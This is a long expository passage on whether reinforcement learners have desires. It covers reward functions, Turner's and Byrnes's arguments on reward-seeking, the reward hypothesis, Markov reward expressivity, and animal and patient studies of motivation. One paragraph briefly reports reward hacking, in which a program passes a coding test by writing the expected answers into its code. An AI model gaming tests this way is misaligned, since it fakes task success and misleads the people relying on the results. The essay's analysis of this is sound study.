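The textbook chapter treats the reward function as part of the agent's environment, even when hardware inside a robot's body computes the reward. It counts anything the agent can't change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and cameras. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge, so an agent could know exactly how its reward function works.

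The reward function is usually part of the training set-up, while the values and the policy are part of the agent, so engineers can delete the reward function once training is over. A robot that only compares stored values will keep turning left. A robot that plans still needs some way to score the outcomes it predicts. Its designers can give it a copy of the reward function, or it can use experience to learn a reward model, which predicts rewards.

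### When someone moves the blood

One night a porter replaces the crate of blood with a bag of laundry, which earns 5 points. Turning left is now really worth 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, less than the 5.4 for turning right.

A model-based robot records where each corridor leads, what is at the end and how much reward to expect for it. If its camera picks up the laundry, the robot updates one entry, recalculates the value of going left and turns right at once, even though it has never earned 5 points in the left corridor.

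A model-free robot has only the stored numbers 8.1 and 5.4, and nothing in the 8.1 records that it came from blood. A picture of laundry therefore doesn't change the number. The robot has to go left, collect the laundry and learn from the result. Suppose it learns from the return of each whole trip at a rate of 0.5, which means it moves the stored value halfway towards the return it has just received:

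new value = old value + 0.5 × (return − old value)

| Trips left since the swap | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | Next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 5.4 | Left |
| 1 | 6.075 | 5.4 | Left |
| 2 | 5.06 | 5.4 | Right |

After two trips the stored value of left is still too high, but it is low enough for the robot to turn right. At a learning rate of 0.1, the robot would have needed 11 trips. If the porter later puts the blood back, a robot that always follows its higher stored value won't discover this, because it will never go left again. Designers therefore usually make a learner try actions with lower stored values now and then.

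Psychologists use a similar change of outcome to tell habits from goal-directed actions in rats. But the robot could turn right immediately without a model if it had often met laundry in training and its state included the camera picture, because it could then have a separate stored value for "laundry on the left". The test therefore works best when the change is new to the agent. A model-based robot can also fail to change course, for instance if a closed door hides the laundry.

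Agents that plan with a model and agents that don't sometimes behave identically. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* gives the example of two tic-tac-toe programs, one of which searches ahead while the other looks up every move in a giant table. The post links planning with a model to goal-directed behaviour, but a commenter replies that model-free systems such as AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, also seem fairly goal-directed, and that the difference is a matter of degree. This is plausible for a large neural network, which may have learned something like a model that nobody programmed into it, but not for a robot with two stored numbers. It also leaves open whether planning amounts to acting for a reason.

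The reward function is fixed in the sense that it gave 10 points for blood and 5 for laundry both before and after the swap. The rewards changed because the porter changed what was in the corridor, and the robot's values and policy changed as it learned. If the environment and the discount are also fixed, the reward function determines which policies are best, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find one. Two robots with the same reward function may also learn to pursue different things if they train in different hospitals.

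### Three meanings of "reward-maximising"

When people call an agent "reward-maximising", they may be making any of three claims:

1. Reward trained it. A learning algorithm used rewards to adjust its policy.
2. It behaves as if it were maximising reward. Its actions are the ones that would earn the most.
3. It represents reward as the thing it seeks, and it selects actions because it expects them to bring reward.

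An agent trained with reward doesn't always behave as if it were maximising reward. The model-free robot, for example, went left twice when going right would have earned more. An agent can also behave as if it were maximising reward without being trained with it. An engineer could have written "turn left at the junction" by hand, and until the swap that program would have earned as much as possible without learning anything.

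In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learners do not, in general, seek reward. When an action earns a high reward, the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led to it. The algorithm needs the reward signal to do this, but the agent doesn't need to detect the signal or have any concept of it.

Turner's test for a "reward optimizer" is what an agent does when it must choose between the task and the reward. Suppose an agent has learned to eat pizza for reward. A reward optimizer would reliably prefer getting the reward without eating pizza to eating pizza without getting the reward. Now suppose a button in the hospital basement adds 10 points to the robot's training record. The robot has never pressed it and has no stored value for doing so, so it keeps fetching blood. This is a good test of what an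 agent pursues, but it doesn't show what the agent represents, because Turner allows that an agent with no explicit representation of reward could still count as a reward optimizer.

He limited his argument to model-free methods that adjust the policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that, even with these methods, a training algorithm that doesn't plan can produce an agent that does. Evolution doesn't plan, but it produced humans, who plan how to win at Go. So even if a training algorithm doesn't plan for reward, we can't infer that the agent it produces doesn't seek reward. The objection is correct, but it shows only that training can produce an agent that seeks reward, not that it must.

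Turner's later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, distinguishes trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake from finding an unintended way to score well. A program that passes a coding test by writing the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to score well, but this is weak evidence that it seeks reward, since it might only have been trying to pass the test. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though, partly because language models have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

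### Byrnes's comparison

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that a planning agent is generally trying to do something other than maximise its reward signal, even though it compares actions by the reward it predicts.

In one thought experiment, an agent makes decisions based on her desires but starts without any. A demon inside her head can edit them. The demon receives the reward signal and her own estimate of how well her desires are being met, and it edits her desires to make the two match. For example, if she gives some situation 10 points of desire and the reward is −5, the demon makes her want that situation less. The demon doesn't understand the world or what her desires are about, so it relies on rules of thumb, such as adjusting her desire for whatever she is thinking about when the reward arrives.

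The agent and the demon together form a reward-maximising system, but the agent by herself is driven by desires. She wants food or friendship and makes plans to get them. In a real program, the learning algorithm corresponds to the demon, and the value function and reward model correspond to the desires.

She could come to desire reward itself. If she is thinking about the reward signal when a reward arrives, the demon may make the signal more desirable to her. But on other occasions it will do the same for food and friends, so Byrnes expects any desire for reward to be one of many.

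Byrnes also considers how people feel about having their desires changed. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream may not mind coming to prefer strawberry, but she would mind very much if her brain gradually stopped her from loving her children. If all she wanted were reward, she would have no reason to mind either change, as long as the reward kept coming.

This seems to apply to the model-based robot. Suppose the blood is back in the left corridor, and the designers secretly cut its reward from 10 points to 1. The robot's reward model still gives blood a 10, so the robot goes left until further training corrects the model. The 10 is a prediction of reward in the sense that training adjusted it to match the rewards the robot received. But the robot's model of the hospital contains corridors and crates, not a reward signal that it might obtain some other way. So its plan seems more accurately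 described as a plan to fetch blood than as a plan to get reward. A robot that did represent the signal, and how to raise it, might plan differently.

Byrnes uses "desire" for anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another. His comparison therefore identifies states that function as desires in this broad sense, but it doesn't show that a program has desires on a theory that requires pleasure. The demon's crude rules of thumb leave the agent with inconsistent desires, so the whole system maximises reward only roughly.

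### The reward hypothesis

Even if an agent doesn't seek reward, perhaps we can describe whatever it does seek in terms of reward. The reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues credit to Sutton, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the dogmas that have shaped the field.

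To find out when the reward hypothesis is true, Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference ranking over histories, and over gambles between histories. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, we can define a reward by setting the reward for each step equal to the utility it adds to the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened, so computing it could require a complete memory. Reinforcement learning usually uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step.

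The fifth axiom that Bowling and colleagues need for a Markov reward is temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A stand for the history A with one extra step t at the beginning. For all A, B and t, the agent must be indifferent between two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

In terms of utilities, this means u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)). Putting the same step t before two histories A and B multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. If picking up blood has a utility of 10 and picking up medicines has a utility of 6, the difference is 4. With an empty stretch of corridor before each, and a discount of 0.9, the difference becomes 3.6. The extra step can shrink the difference but can't make medicines better than blood.

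The theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward function r and a discount function γ such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) and the expected utilities match the preferences. The discount can vary from step to step. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number leaves the preferences unchanged, but adding a constant to the rewards can change them, which fits what happened when the designers subtracted 5.

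The reward hypothesis is therefore true of goals that satisfy the axioms and false of others. Suppose the hospital wants its robot to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping the expected number of collisions below a limit. A fast route breaks the limit, so the hospital prefers a slower one that stays within it. If each route is mixed half and half with a third that is very slow and very safe, both mixtures may satisfy the limit, and the hospital then prefers the one containing the fast route. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that some constrained goals fall outside their theorem. The hospital's goal is a common kind of safety rule, which is a reason not to dismiss it as irrational.

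### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Alice might specify the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of possible sequences of events. For each type of task, they prove that there are some Alice can't convey with any Markov reward.

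In a version of one of their examples, the robot passes two junctions on every trip, and at each one the left and right corridors lead to the same place. Alice wants it to turn left at exactly one junction, and she doesn't mind which. Let a and b be the discounted rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and c and d the corresponding rewards at the second.

- The acceptable policies, left then right and right then left, earn a + d and b + c.
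- The unacceptable policies, left twice and right twice, earn a + c and b + d.

Both pairs add up to a + b + c + d. So if the acceptable policies both earn the highest possible total, the unacceptable ones must earn it too. No choice of rewards makes only the acceptable policies best.

Alice can't make the reward at the second junction depend on what the robot did at the first unless the robot's state includes a memory of its first turn. With that memory, she can reward it for doing the opposite at the second. Bowling and colleagues note that adding this information to the state resolves the problem, and they trace the original failure to a violation of their fifth axiom. What a reward function can express therefore depends on how the designer describes the robot's situation.

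Other examples are harder to repair. Suppose Alice insists that the robot turn left in a basement it never enters. A robot that would turn left there earns the same rewards as one that would turn right, so no reward function can favour the first over the second. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a goal in their sense, because the two robots produce the same histories. But designers can reasonably care what a robot would do in an emergency that never happens.

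Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested in small environments, and nearly every setting had some sets that no Markov reward could express. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer of the sets a reward could express. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. And they prove that a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function expresses it in both. A designer who doesn't know where the robot will work may therefore be unable to write a fixed reward function for the task.

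*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) looks at multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express a task, while Abel and colleagues give only counterexamples. It keeps the discount rate fixed, whereas Bowling and colleagues let it vary, so the two sets of conditions are not directly comparable.

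### Goals without inner states

These theorems are about which goals a reward function can express, and they don't require the agent to have those goals. Bowling and colleagues first prove their result for an agent's own preferences and then extend it to a designer's preferences. If a hospital manager's preferences satisfy the axioms, a reward function can express them even if the robot has no preferences. The same function can train both a model-free and a model-based robot. Abel and colleagues leave to future work whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

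An agent can have a goal that no Markov reward can express. A woman may want very much to walk home from work by a different route from the one she took that morning, but a reward that depends only on which street she is in and which way she turns can't express what she wants.

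## Experiments on animals and patients with impaired motivation

Theorems about reward show which goals a designer can express, but they don't explain what gets a rat to press a lever or a person to leave a chair. If choice depends on some process, choices should change when that process fails. Experimenters therefore change what an animal needs, block a chemical in its brain, or test people whose injuries have left them with little motivation.

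### When the food is no longer worth having

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a classic experiment in 1981. Rats pressed a lever to earn one type of food pellet and received another type for free. The experimenters then made each rat averse to one of the two types by pairing it with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, they returned the lever but delivered no food. Rats averse to the pellets they had earned pressed less than rats averse to the free ones.

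The last stage had to take place without food, because otherwise the rats could have learned by pressing the lever that it now produced something nasty, much as the model-free robot had to collect the laundry before its stored value fell. Without food, the rats had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. Feeling generally unwell can't explain the result, because both groups had been ill.

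In 1982 Adams reported that this sensitivity can disappear with practice. Rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less once the food had made them ill, but rats trained with 500 pressed about as much as before. Psychologists call this a habit. The rat keeps working for food it no longer wants, so not every action needs a current desire for its usual result. But habits are the actions that least resemble choice. It is unclear how easily people form such habits in the laboratory, since Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce them through longer training had failed.

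Bernard Balleine, who worked with Dickinson, studied what happens when an animal's needs change. He taught well-fed rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, then tested them when they were hungry, again without delivering any food. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Likewise, rats that had learned to press while hungry slowed down when full only if they had already eaten the food while full.

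Dickinson and Balleine concluded that a need such as hunger changes how much an animal values food as a goal only once the animal has learned from experience how good the food is in that state. This fits Hume's view that the prospect of pleasure makes us want things, though the experiments measure how much animals press a lever, not how much pleasure they feel.

### Where an animal's rewards come from

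A training program gives a robot a numerical reward after each step, but a rat receives only sensations, such as a taste or a smell, and its brain has to work out what they are worth. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox. Reinforcement learning explains how rewards shape behaviour, but not where an animal's rewards come from.

The hypothalamus signals hunger and fatigue to the brain's reward circuits, which partly supports the view that evolution built a reward function into the brain. But a hamburger is also worth less to a committed vegetarian, or to someone nervous about an exam. We could treat hunger as part of the agent's environment, as the textbook treats a robot's motors, but it is harder to treat a moral conviction that way.

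Juechems and Summerfield adapt an older theory in which an animal's brain represents both its current internal state and a desired state, or setpoint. In a simple version with two needs, the distance between the states is

D = √(water shortfall² + food shortfall²)

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D.

Suppose a rat is 4 units short of water and 3 units short of food, so D = 5. One unit of water reduces D to about 4.24, a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to about 4.47, a reward of 0.53, so the rat should drink. Once it has drunk enough to be only 1 unit short of water, a unit of food gives a reward of 0.93, while the same amount of water as before gives 0.16, less than a quarter of the reward it gave at first.

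Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire setpoints for things like money, health and status. A student who decides to become a lawyer can then take whatever steps bring her closer to that goal, without comparing the rewards of every possible future. In one experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices depended on both how many animals were on offer and which kind they had fewer of, and activity in part of the frontal cortex tracked how far each choice corrected the imbalance. However, a balanced zoo paid best, so people may have kept it balanced only for the money.

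The theory does not easily explain behaviour that meets no need. Animals keep eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink saccharin solution, which contains no nourishment. Juechems and Summerfield accept that animals do some things simply because they like them.

A setpoint has the direction of fit that Michael Smith ascribes to desires, but a thermostat has a setpoint too. Unlike the thermostat, the rat weighs several setpoints against each other and learns which actions bring it closer to them.

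### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that an animal can still enjoy food without trying to get it. They used a toxin to destroy nerve cells that release dopamine in rats' brains, removing up to 99 per cent of the dopamine from the regions they targeted. The rats stopped feeding themselves and would have starved without artificial feeding. But when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as healthy rats do, and they gaped at bitter quinine.

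In Berridge and Robinson's terms, the rats lost "wanting" but kept "liking". They use quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. "Wanting" is a process that makes food, or a sign of food, attractive enough to approach. It can also increase without an increase in "liking". Mice with unusually high dopamine run faster towards a sweet reward, but their faces show no extra enjoyment when they taste it.

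"Wanting" can also respond to a new need immediately. In a 2013 experiment, Robinson and Berridge taught rats that when a particular lever appeared, they would get a squirt of disgustingly salty water. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that make the body crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over to sniff and nibble it, although they had never enjoyed the salty water. Balleine's rats, by contrast, had to eat the food while hungry before they would work harder for it. So rats seem to have at least two kinds of motivation. One draws them towards signs of whatever the body needs now, while the other depends on what they have learned about how good an outcome is.

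These findings are a problem for anyone who identifies desire with pleasure, because the dopamine-depleted rats seem to have lost motivation while still feeling pleasure. But rats with so little dopamine also have difficulty moving, so their failure to eat doesn't by itself prove that they had stopped wanting food. Proving it requires an animal that can still move about and choose.

### Rats that won't climb for more food

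John Salamone and his colleagues designed a maze with four food pellets behind a 44-centimetre barrier at the end of one arm and two unobstructed pellets at the end of the other. Healthy rats usually climbed the barrier. Rats with depleted dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuit, mostly went to the arm with two pellets.

When Salamone's group removed the barrier, the rats preferred the arm with more food, so they could still tell which arm that was. They could also still climb, and did so when the other arm was empty. The rats could still choose, and still preferred more food to less, but they had become less willing to work for it.

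Rats with dopamine loss could choose the open arm because food attracts them less or because effort puts them off more. Suppose a healthy rat values each pellet at 1 and the effort of climbing at −1.5. Climbing the barrier for four pellets is then worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which beats the 2 in the open arm. If dopamine loss halves the value of food, climbing is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the open arm is worth 1. If it doubles the effort penalty instead, climbing is worth 4 − 3 = 1 and the open arm is worth 2. In both cases the rat chooses the open arm, but it still prefers four pellets when there is no barrier and climbs when the alternative is nothing.

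Salamone has other evidence that the rats don't simply care less about food. When rats can either press a lever for tasty pellets or eat ordinary chow for free, drugs that block dopamine make them press less and eat more chow, whereas feeding them beforehand reduces both pressing and chow eating. In people, *Reward sensitivity deficits modulated by dopamine are associated with apathy* reports that patients with Parkinson's disease will make more effort for the same reward when they take dopamine medication. The medication may make the effort seem smaller, make the reward matter more, or both.

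### Gambling after frontal damage

The neuroscientists Antoine Bechara and Antonio Damasio studied people who seemed to reason normally but made disastrous decisions in everyday life. These patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. In the Iowa gambling task, a player turns over cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry such large penalties that the player loses an average of $250 for every ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card, but the player gains an average of $250 for every ten.

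In a 1997 study by Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues, ten healthy people learned to prefer the good decks, but six patients didn't. The healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck, even before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients never developed this response, and the three who eventually worked out which decks were bad still chose from them. Damasio's explanation is that people need bodily feelings, which he calls somatic markers, to steer them away from bad options, because knowledge alone isn't enough.

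Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged part of this in 2004. The original experimenters had asked players fairly open questions about what they thought was going on. Maia and McClelland asked healthy players to rate each deck and predict its results, and found that players who chose well usually already knew which decks were better. So we don't need to suppose that unconscious feelings guided them before they knew. But their finding doesn't explain why three patients chose decks they knew were bad.

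In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suggested another explanation for the patients' losses. The bad decks begin with several wins, so a player first learns to like them and then has to change her mind. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties appeared early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. The patients' main difficulty may therefore be abandoning a learned preference, which would resemble a rat's habit more than an absence of feeling.

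Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex doesn't simply abolish motivation either. *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward* (Manohar and Husain, 2016) measured how the eye movements of 19 patients with such damage responded to the prospect of money. It notes that evidence from people with damage confined to this area is scarce, and that earlier results about their motivation and emotions conflict. The Iowa task gives some support, largely from three people, to the idea that knowing which option is better isn't always enough to make someone choose it.

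### Patients who wait for a prompt

A much purer loss of motivation can follow damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) described three patients who had normal intelligence and little or no difficulty moving, but were inert until someone stimulated them. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) gave the condition its current name and added that patients typically say their minds are empty when nobody is prompting them.

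*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* gives several case histories. A 64-year-old retired police officer never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating, and ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. The parents of a 19-year-old woman left her on a bench one morning for a short rest, and she was still there after sunset. On another day she got badly sunburnt because she stayed where she was as the shade of her umbrella moved away.

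The most interesting case for the dispute about Hume is that of a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After small strokes on both sides of his brain, he would sit silently in front of his neurologist until asked a question, which he usually answered well. He said he had been thinking of nothing. He showed no sign of sadness or anxiety in seven years, and he still did some of his teaching. "I do things just because I ought to," he explained, "without any liking or enthusiasm."

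This sounds like someone moved by a judgement without a desire, as John McDowell thinks people can be. A Humean could say that a calm passion for duty had survived. But the professor also said that he taught only as a routine, so habit may explain much of what he still did. And if his sense of what he ought to do could move him as it once had, it is odd that in seven years he never started a conversation with his neurologist. He also did very badly on a test of discovering a rule for sorting cards, so he had lost more than motivation.

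*Disconnecting force from money* (Schmidt, Forgeot D'Arc and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment that can separate some of these possibilities. It compared 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. In one task, the experimenters told participants how hard to squeeze a grip. In the other, squeezing harder won them a larger share of the money, and the amount at stake varied. Electrodes on the skin measured their emotional response to that amount.

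The patients with auto-activation deficit followed the instructions as well as the Parkinson's patients did, and their skin responded about as strongly to the money. But unlike the Parkinson's patients, they squeezed no harder for large sums than for small ones. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage had disconnected the patients' actions from their emotional evaluation of rewards.

In *How the brain translates money into force* (2007), healthy volunteers squeezed harder for larger sums even when they couldn't report how much was at stake. The stroke patients in *To engage or not engage* squeezed harder for larger rewards, just as healthy people did. That makes it less likely that the effect Schmidt and colleagues found comes from brain damage in general.

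The skin measurements are harder to interpret because sweating shows arousal rather than pleasure, and two groups of patients can respond alike because both respond weakly. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* describes people with this syndrome as having flattened emotions and only brief reactions to emotional events. So the patients probably registered that more money was at stake, but they may not have cared about it as much as they once did.

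*Why Don't You Try Harder?* reports a similar test that bears on Smith's appeal to depression. In this grip experiment, depressed patients squeezed harder when emotionally aroused but not when offered larger rewards, although they felt that they had tried harder when more money was at stake. This suggests that reward still affected them but no longer affected how much force they produced. The experiment doesn't settle whether a moral belief can fail in the same way.

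### Have the patients lost choice, or only its beginning?

If a prompt is all these patients need, they may still be able to choose and have lost only the ability to get started. According to Laplane and Dubois, outside stimulation can completely reverse the condition. Leu-Semenescu, Uguccioni and colleagues (2013), in *Sleep and dream mentations in auto-activation deficit*, call it partly reversible, and the article with the professor's case history notes that prompting sometimes fails. A prompt may also do more than get a patient started. A nurse who tells a patient to get dressed is also giving him a goal.

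The most detailed experiment on one of these patients involved KD, a 41-year-old man who had had strokes on both sides of the basal ganglia. He lost his job and didn't apply for unemployment benefit, and he never set up his music system after moving because he "couldn't be bothered". Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, asked him to watch a traffic light and look at a target when it turned green. The longer he took, the smaller the payment, but moving too early cost him 10p. Because an eye movement takes about a fifth of a second to prepare, he could win the larger sums only if he began preparing before the light changed.

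Nineteen healthy volunteers gambled in this way on 42 per cent of trials, and half of those gambles succeeded. KD made early movements on 8 per cent of trials, and only 2.2 per cent of all his movements were successful gambles. He earned 14p a trial, compared with their 18p. In a second test, only targets on one side paid. The volunteers took 206 milliseconds to look towards that side and 219 to look towards the other, while KD took 235 and 236 respectively.

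An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, KD began to gamble. His early movements rose from 14 per cent in the first hundred trials to 43 per cent in the last. Practice alone probably does not explain this, because six volunteers who repeated the test without the drug hardly changed. Longer treatment with a different drug, which acts on dopamine receptors, made him more motivated and sociable. These results are strong evidence that he had kept the abilities he needed for the task, but they come from one man. Trials of dopamine drugs for apathy in Parkinson's disease have had mixed results.

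Motivation affects both what people aim at and how vigorously they pursue it. *Premovement activity in the mesocortical system links peak force but not initiation* calls these its directing and energising effects, and finds that even starting a squeeze and squeezing hard depend partly on different brain activity. Schmidt's grip task measures vigour, while KD's tests measure how quickly he moved and whether he would risk moving early. None of these tests gives patients a choice between a large and a small reward for equal effort, as Salamone's experiment did once the barrier was removed. A patient who reliably took the larger reward would still be able to choose between goals, even if he hardly ever started to pursue one. Some patients may be unable to do even this, since the police officer was reportedly indifferent between dishes, but his family's account of how he ate is weaker evidence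 than an experiment would be.

Some further evidence suggests that the problem lies in acting for a reward. In *Reward sensitivity and action in Parkinson's disease patients with and without apathy*, the pupils of more apathetic patients responded less to the prospect of reward, but only when the patients were taking dopamine medication and had to make a quick eye movement to get the reward. Apathy made no such difference when they had to keep still.

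The patients rarely begin to deliberate, so they rarely choose in the demanding sense. The professor could answer questions, but he reported having no thoughts between them. This fits Aristotle's view that practical thinking begins from something we want. But a general loss of mental activity would have the same effect, even if wanting played no part in starting to think. Laplane favoured an explanation of this kind, in which the damaged basal ganglia no longer activate the frontal cortex. *Athymhormia* argues instead that the damage breaks a circuit connecting emotion with action. In one of its cases, a salesman's memory and reasoning recovered over the year after two small strokes, but his motivation did not. This makes a general failure of the cortex less likely, although it doesn't rule out a more selective one.

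So the patients seem to have lost more of their ability to initiate a choice than of their ability to make one. They also show that a person can understand that one outcome is more rewarding, and respond to it emotionally, without acting accordingly. Something else must connect evaluation with action, at least in people. These patients have lost many of their desires if we define desire by its effect on action, but they may have kept more of them than their behaviour suggests if we define it by feeling. However, samples are small, and *Fronto-motor circuits linked to effort-based decision-making and apathy in healthy subjects* warns that the illness itself, or the brain's compensation for it, can distort comparisons between patients.

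### Why preferences would evolve

None of this shows that an agent without a mammal's brain needs anything similar. It would help to know what problem these systems evolved to solve, and whether it has other solutions.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that the evolutionary case for beliefs is stronger than the case for preferences, an argument set out in *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015). A cockroach runs when it feels a puff of air, and this works because the puff usually comes from a predator. But many animals live among others that deceive them. Reed warblers, for example, have to detect cuckoo eggs that look like their own, so they combine evidence from size, colour, timing and recent sightings of cuckoos. Sterelny thinks beliefs evolved from the need to combine several clues and use the result in more than one way.

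He says the signals inside an animal's body are not deceptive, because all its organs benefit when it survives. Evolution should therefore make signals such as thirst clear and reliable. A built-in order of priority among thirst, hunger and fear could then determine what the animal does, and it would gain little from also having preferences about drinks.

Spurrett replies that internal signals can mislead without deception. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors that evolved to detect sugar. Feeling cold depends on combining signals from receptors spread very unevenly over the skin. The nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, and the lips have almost none.

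His better argument is that an animal with perfect information about what its body needs still wouldn't know from that alone what to do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. Each option takes a different amount of time and energy, and some carry a risk of being eaten. Food usually contains water, so one meal may serve two needs. A fixed order of priority can handle some of these cases, but an animal that learns the results of its actions and ranks the actions accordingly will often do better.

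Spurrett also thinks Sterelny expects too much of a preference. For Sterelny, a preference is a representation of a goal that an animal can use to plan. Spurrett thinks the core of our ordinary idea of desire is strength of motivation, so that an agent with two incompatible options does whichever it wants more. This is a reasonable account of the least that a desire involves, but it leaves out the representation of an outcome, which Adams and Dickinson's rats seem to have had.

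In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. A dog uses the same legs for walking and scratching and can't do both at once, so its nervous system needs some way to choose between them. Experimenters have found that brain cells involved in selecting eye movements respond according to the reward the animal has learned to expect from each target. Such a system needs to rank actions, but it can do so without a model of the world, as model-free learning programs do.

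Spurrett argues that an animal can rank actions according to its situation without having beliefs about that situation. Detecting something isn't enough for believing it, he says, because a belief has to be available even when its object is absent. He presents all this only as a way evolution could have gone.

Even if he is right, he has shown that preferences are useful to animals with complicated bodies and many needs, not that they are necessary. He allows that fixed reflexes, switching between broad modes such as resting and fleeing, or a robot's lookup table could also settle the competition between movements. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they come across, including other sea slugs' eggs. They don't eat their own because they release a hormone while laying that stops their mouths from moving.

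## Whether a reinforcement learner has desires

Whether a reinforcement learner has desires depends on what a desire is. A hormone stops a sea slug from eating its own eggs, as a preference might, but few people would say that the slug wants to spare them. Philosophers have five main theories of desire, which we can compare using the hospital robot. The robot turns left at the junction to fetch blood because turning left has a value of 8.1 and turning right has a value of 5.4. Its desire, if it has one, might be the reward function that gives 10 points for blood, the value function that assigns 8.1 to turning left, or the policy of taking the action with the higher value.

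### A disposition to bring something about

Most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desires are essentially motivations, as Lauria and Deonna observe in *The Nature of Desire* (2017). In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. For example, a man who wants beer and wrongly believes there is some in the fridge will go to the fridge. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, allows perceptions and memories to take the place of beliefs, so that a dog can have desires too.

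The theory directly explains why desires move us, and it also explains why they end. A woman who wants to talk to her boss about a pay rise stops wanting to once she has done it, because someone who believes that a thing has already happened is no longer disposed to bring it about. Philosophers call this the death of desire. To the objection that a liking for chocolate outlasts any particular bar, Pineda-Oliva replies that a liking is a tendency to form desires rather than a desire itself, and that each of those desires ends when the person has eaten.

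A model-based robot does well by this standard. It takes whatever route its model predicts will lead to blood, turns right as soon as its camera shows laundry on the left, and stops when it has picked up a crate. If its model of the hospital counts as a set of beliefs, the robot desires blood. The reward function can't be this desire, because engineers could delete it after training and the robot would still go left. The value of 10 that the robot's own reward model assigns to blood is more like a liking for chocolate, because it remains after the trip. The best candidate is the value of 8.1, because it counts only future reward and no such value remains once the trip is over.

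The model-free robot, which has only two stored numbers, is a harder case. Pineda-Oliva distinguishes desires from habits, such as his own pacing when he answers the phone. A habit responds to one kind of stimulus and always produces the same behaviour. The model-free robot turned left with laundry in plain view. This is odd if it wanted blood, but not if it had only a habit of turning left. A model-free learner with stored values for every position in the hospital could reach the blood from anywhere, and would come closer to having a desire for it.

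### Radioman

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man, known as Radioman, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees to be off. He doesn't do it to hear anything, and he gets no pleasure from it. Quinn thought this disposition gave the man no reason to turn on a radio, even when he would lose nothing by it. If desires give people some reason to act, then Radioman has the disposition without the desire, and the motivational theory of desire is false.

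Pineda-Oliva thinks the case seems strange only because turning on the radio is an end in itself. People do things for their own sake all the time, such as watching a bird fly, and we readily explain this by saying that they want to. He also changes the example so that the man is disposed to be in noisy places, and in a quiet room he opens the windows, sings or turns on a radio. We would readily say that this man wants noise. If Radioman says he hates turning on radios, he may be like an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it.

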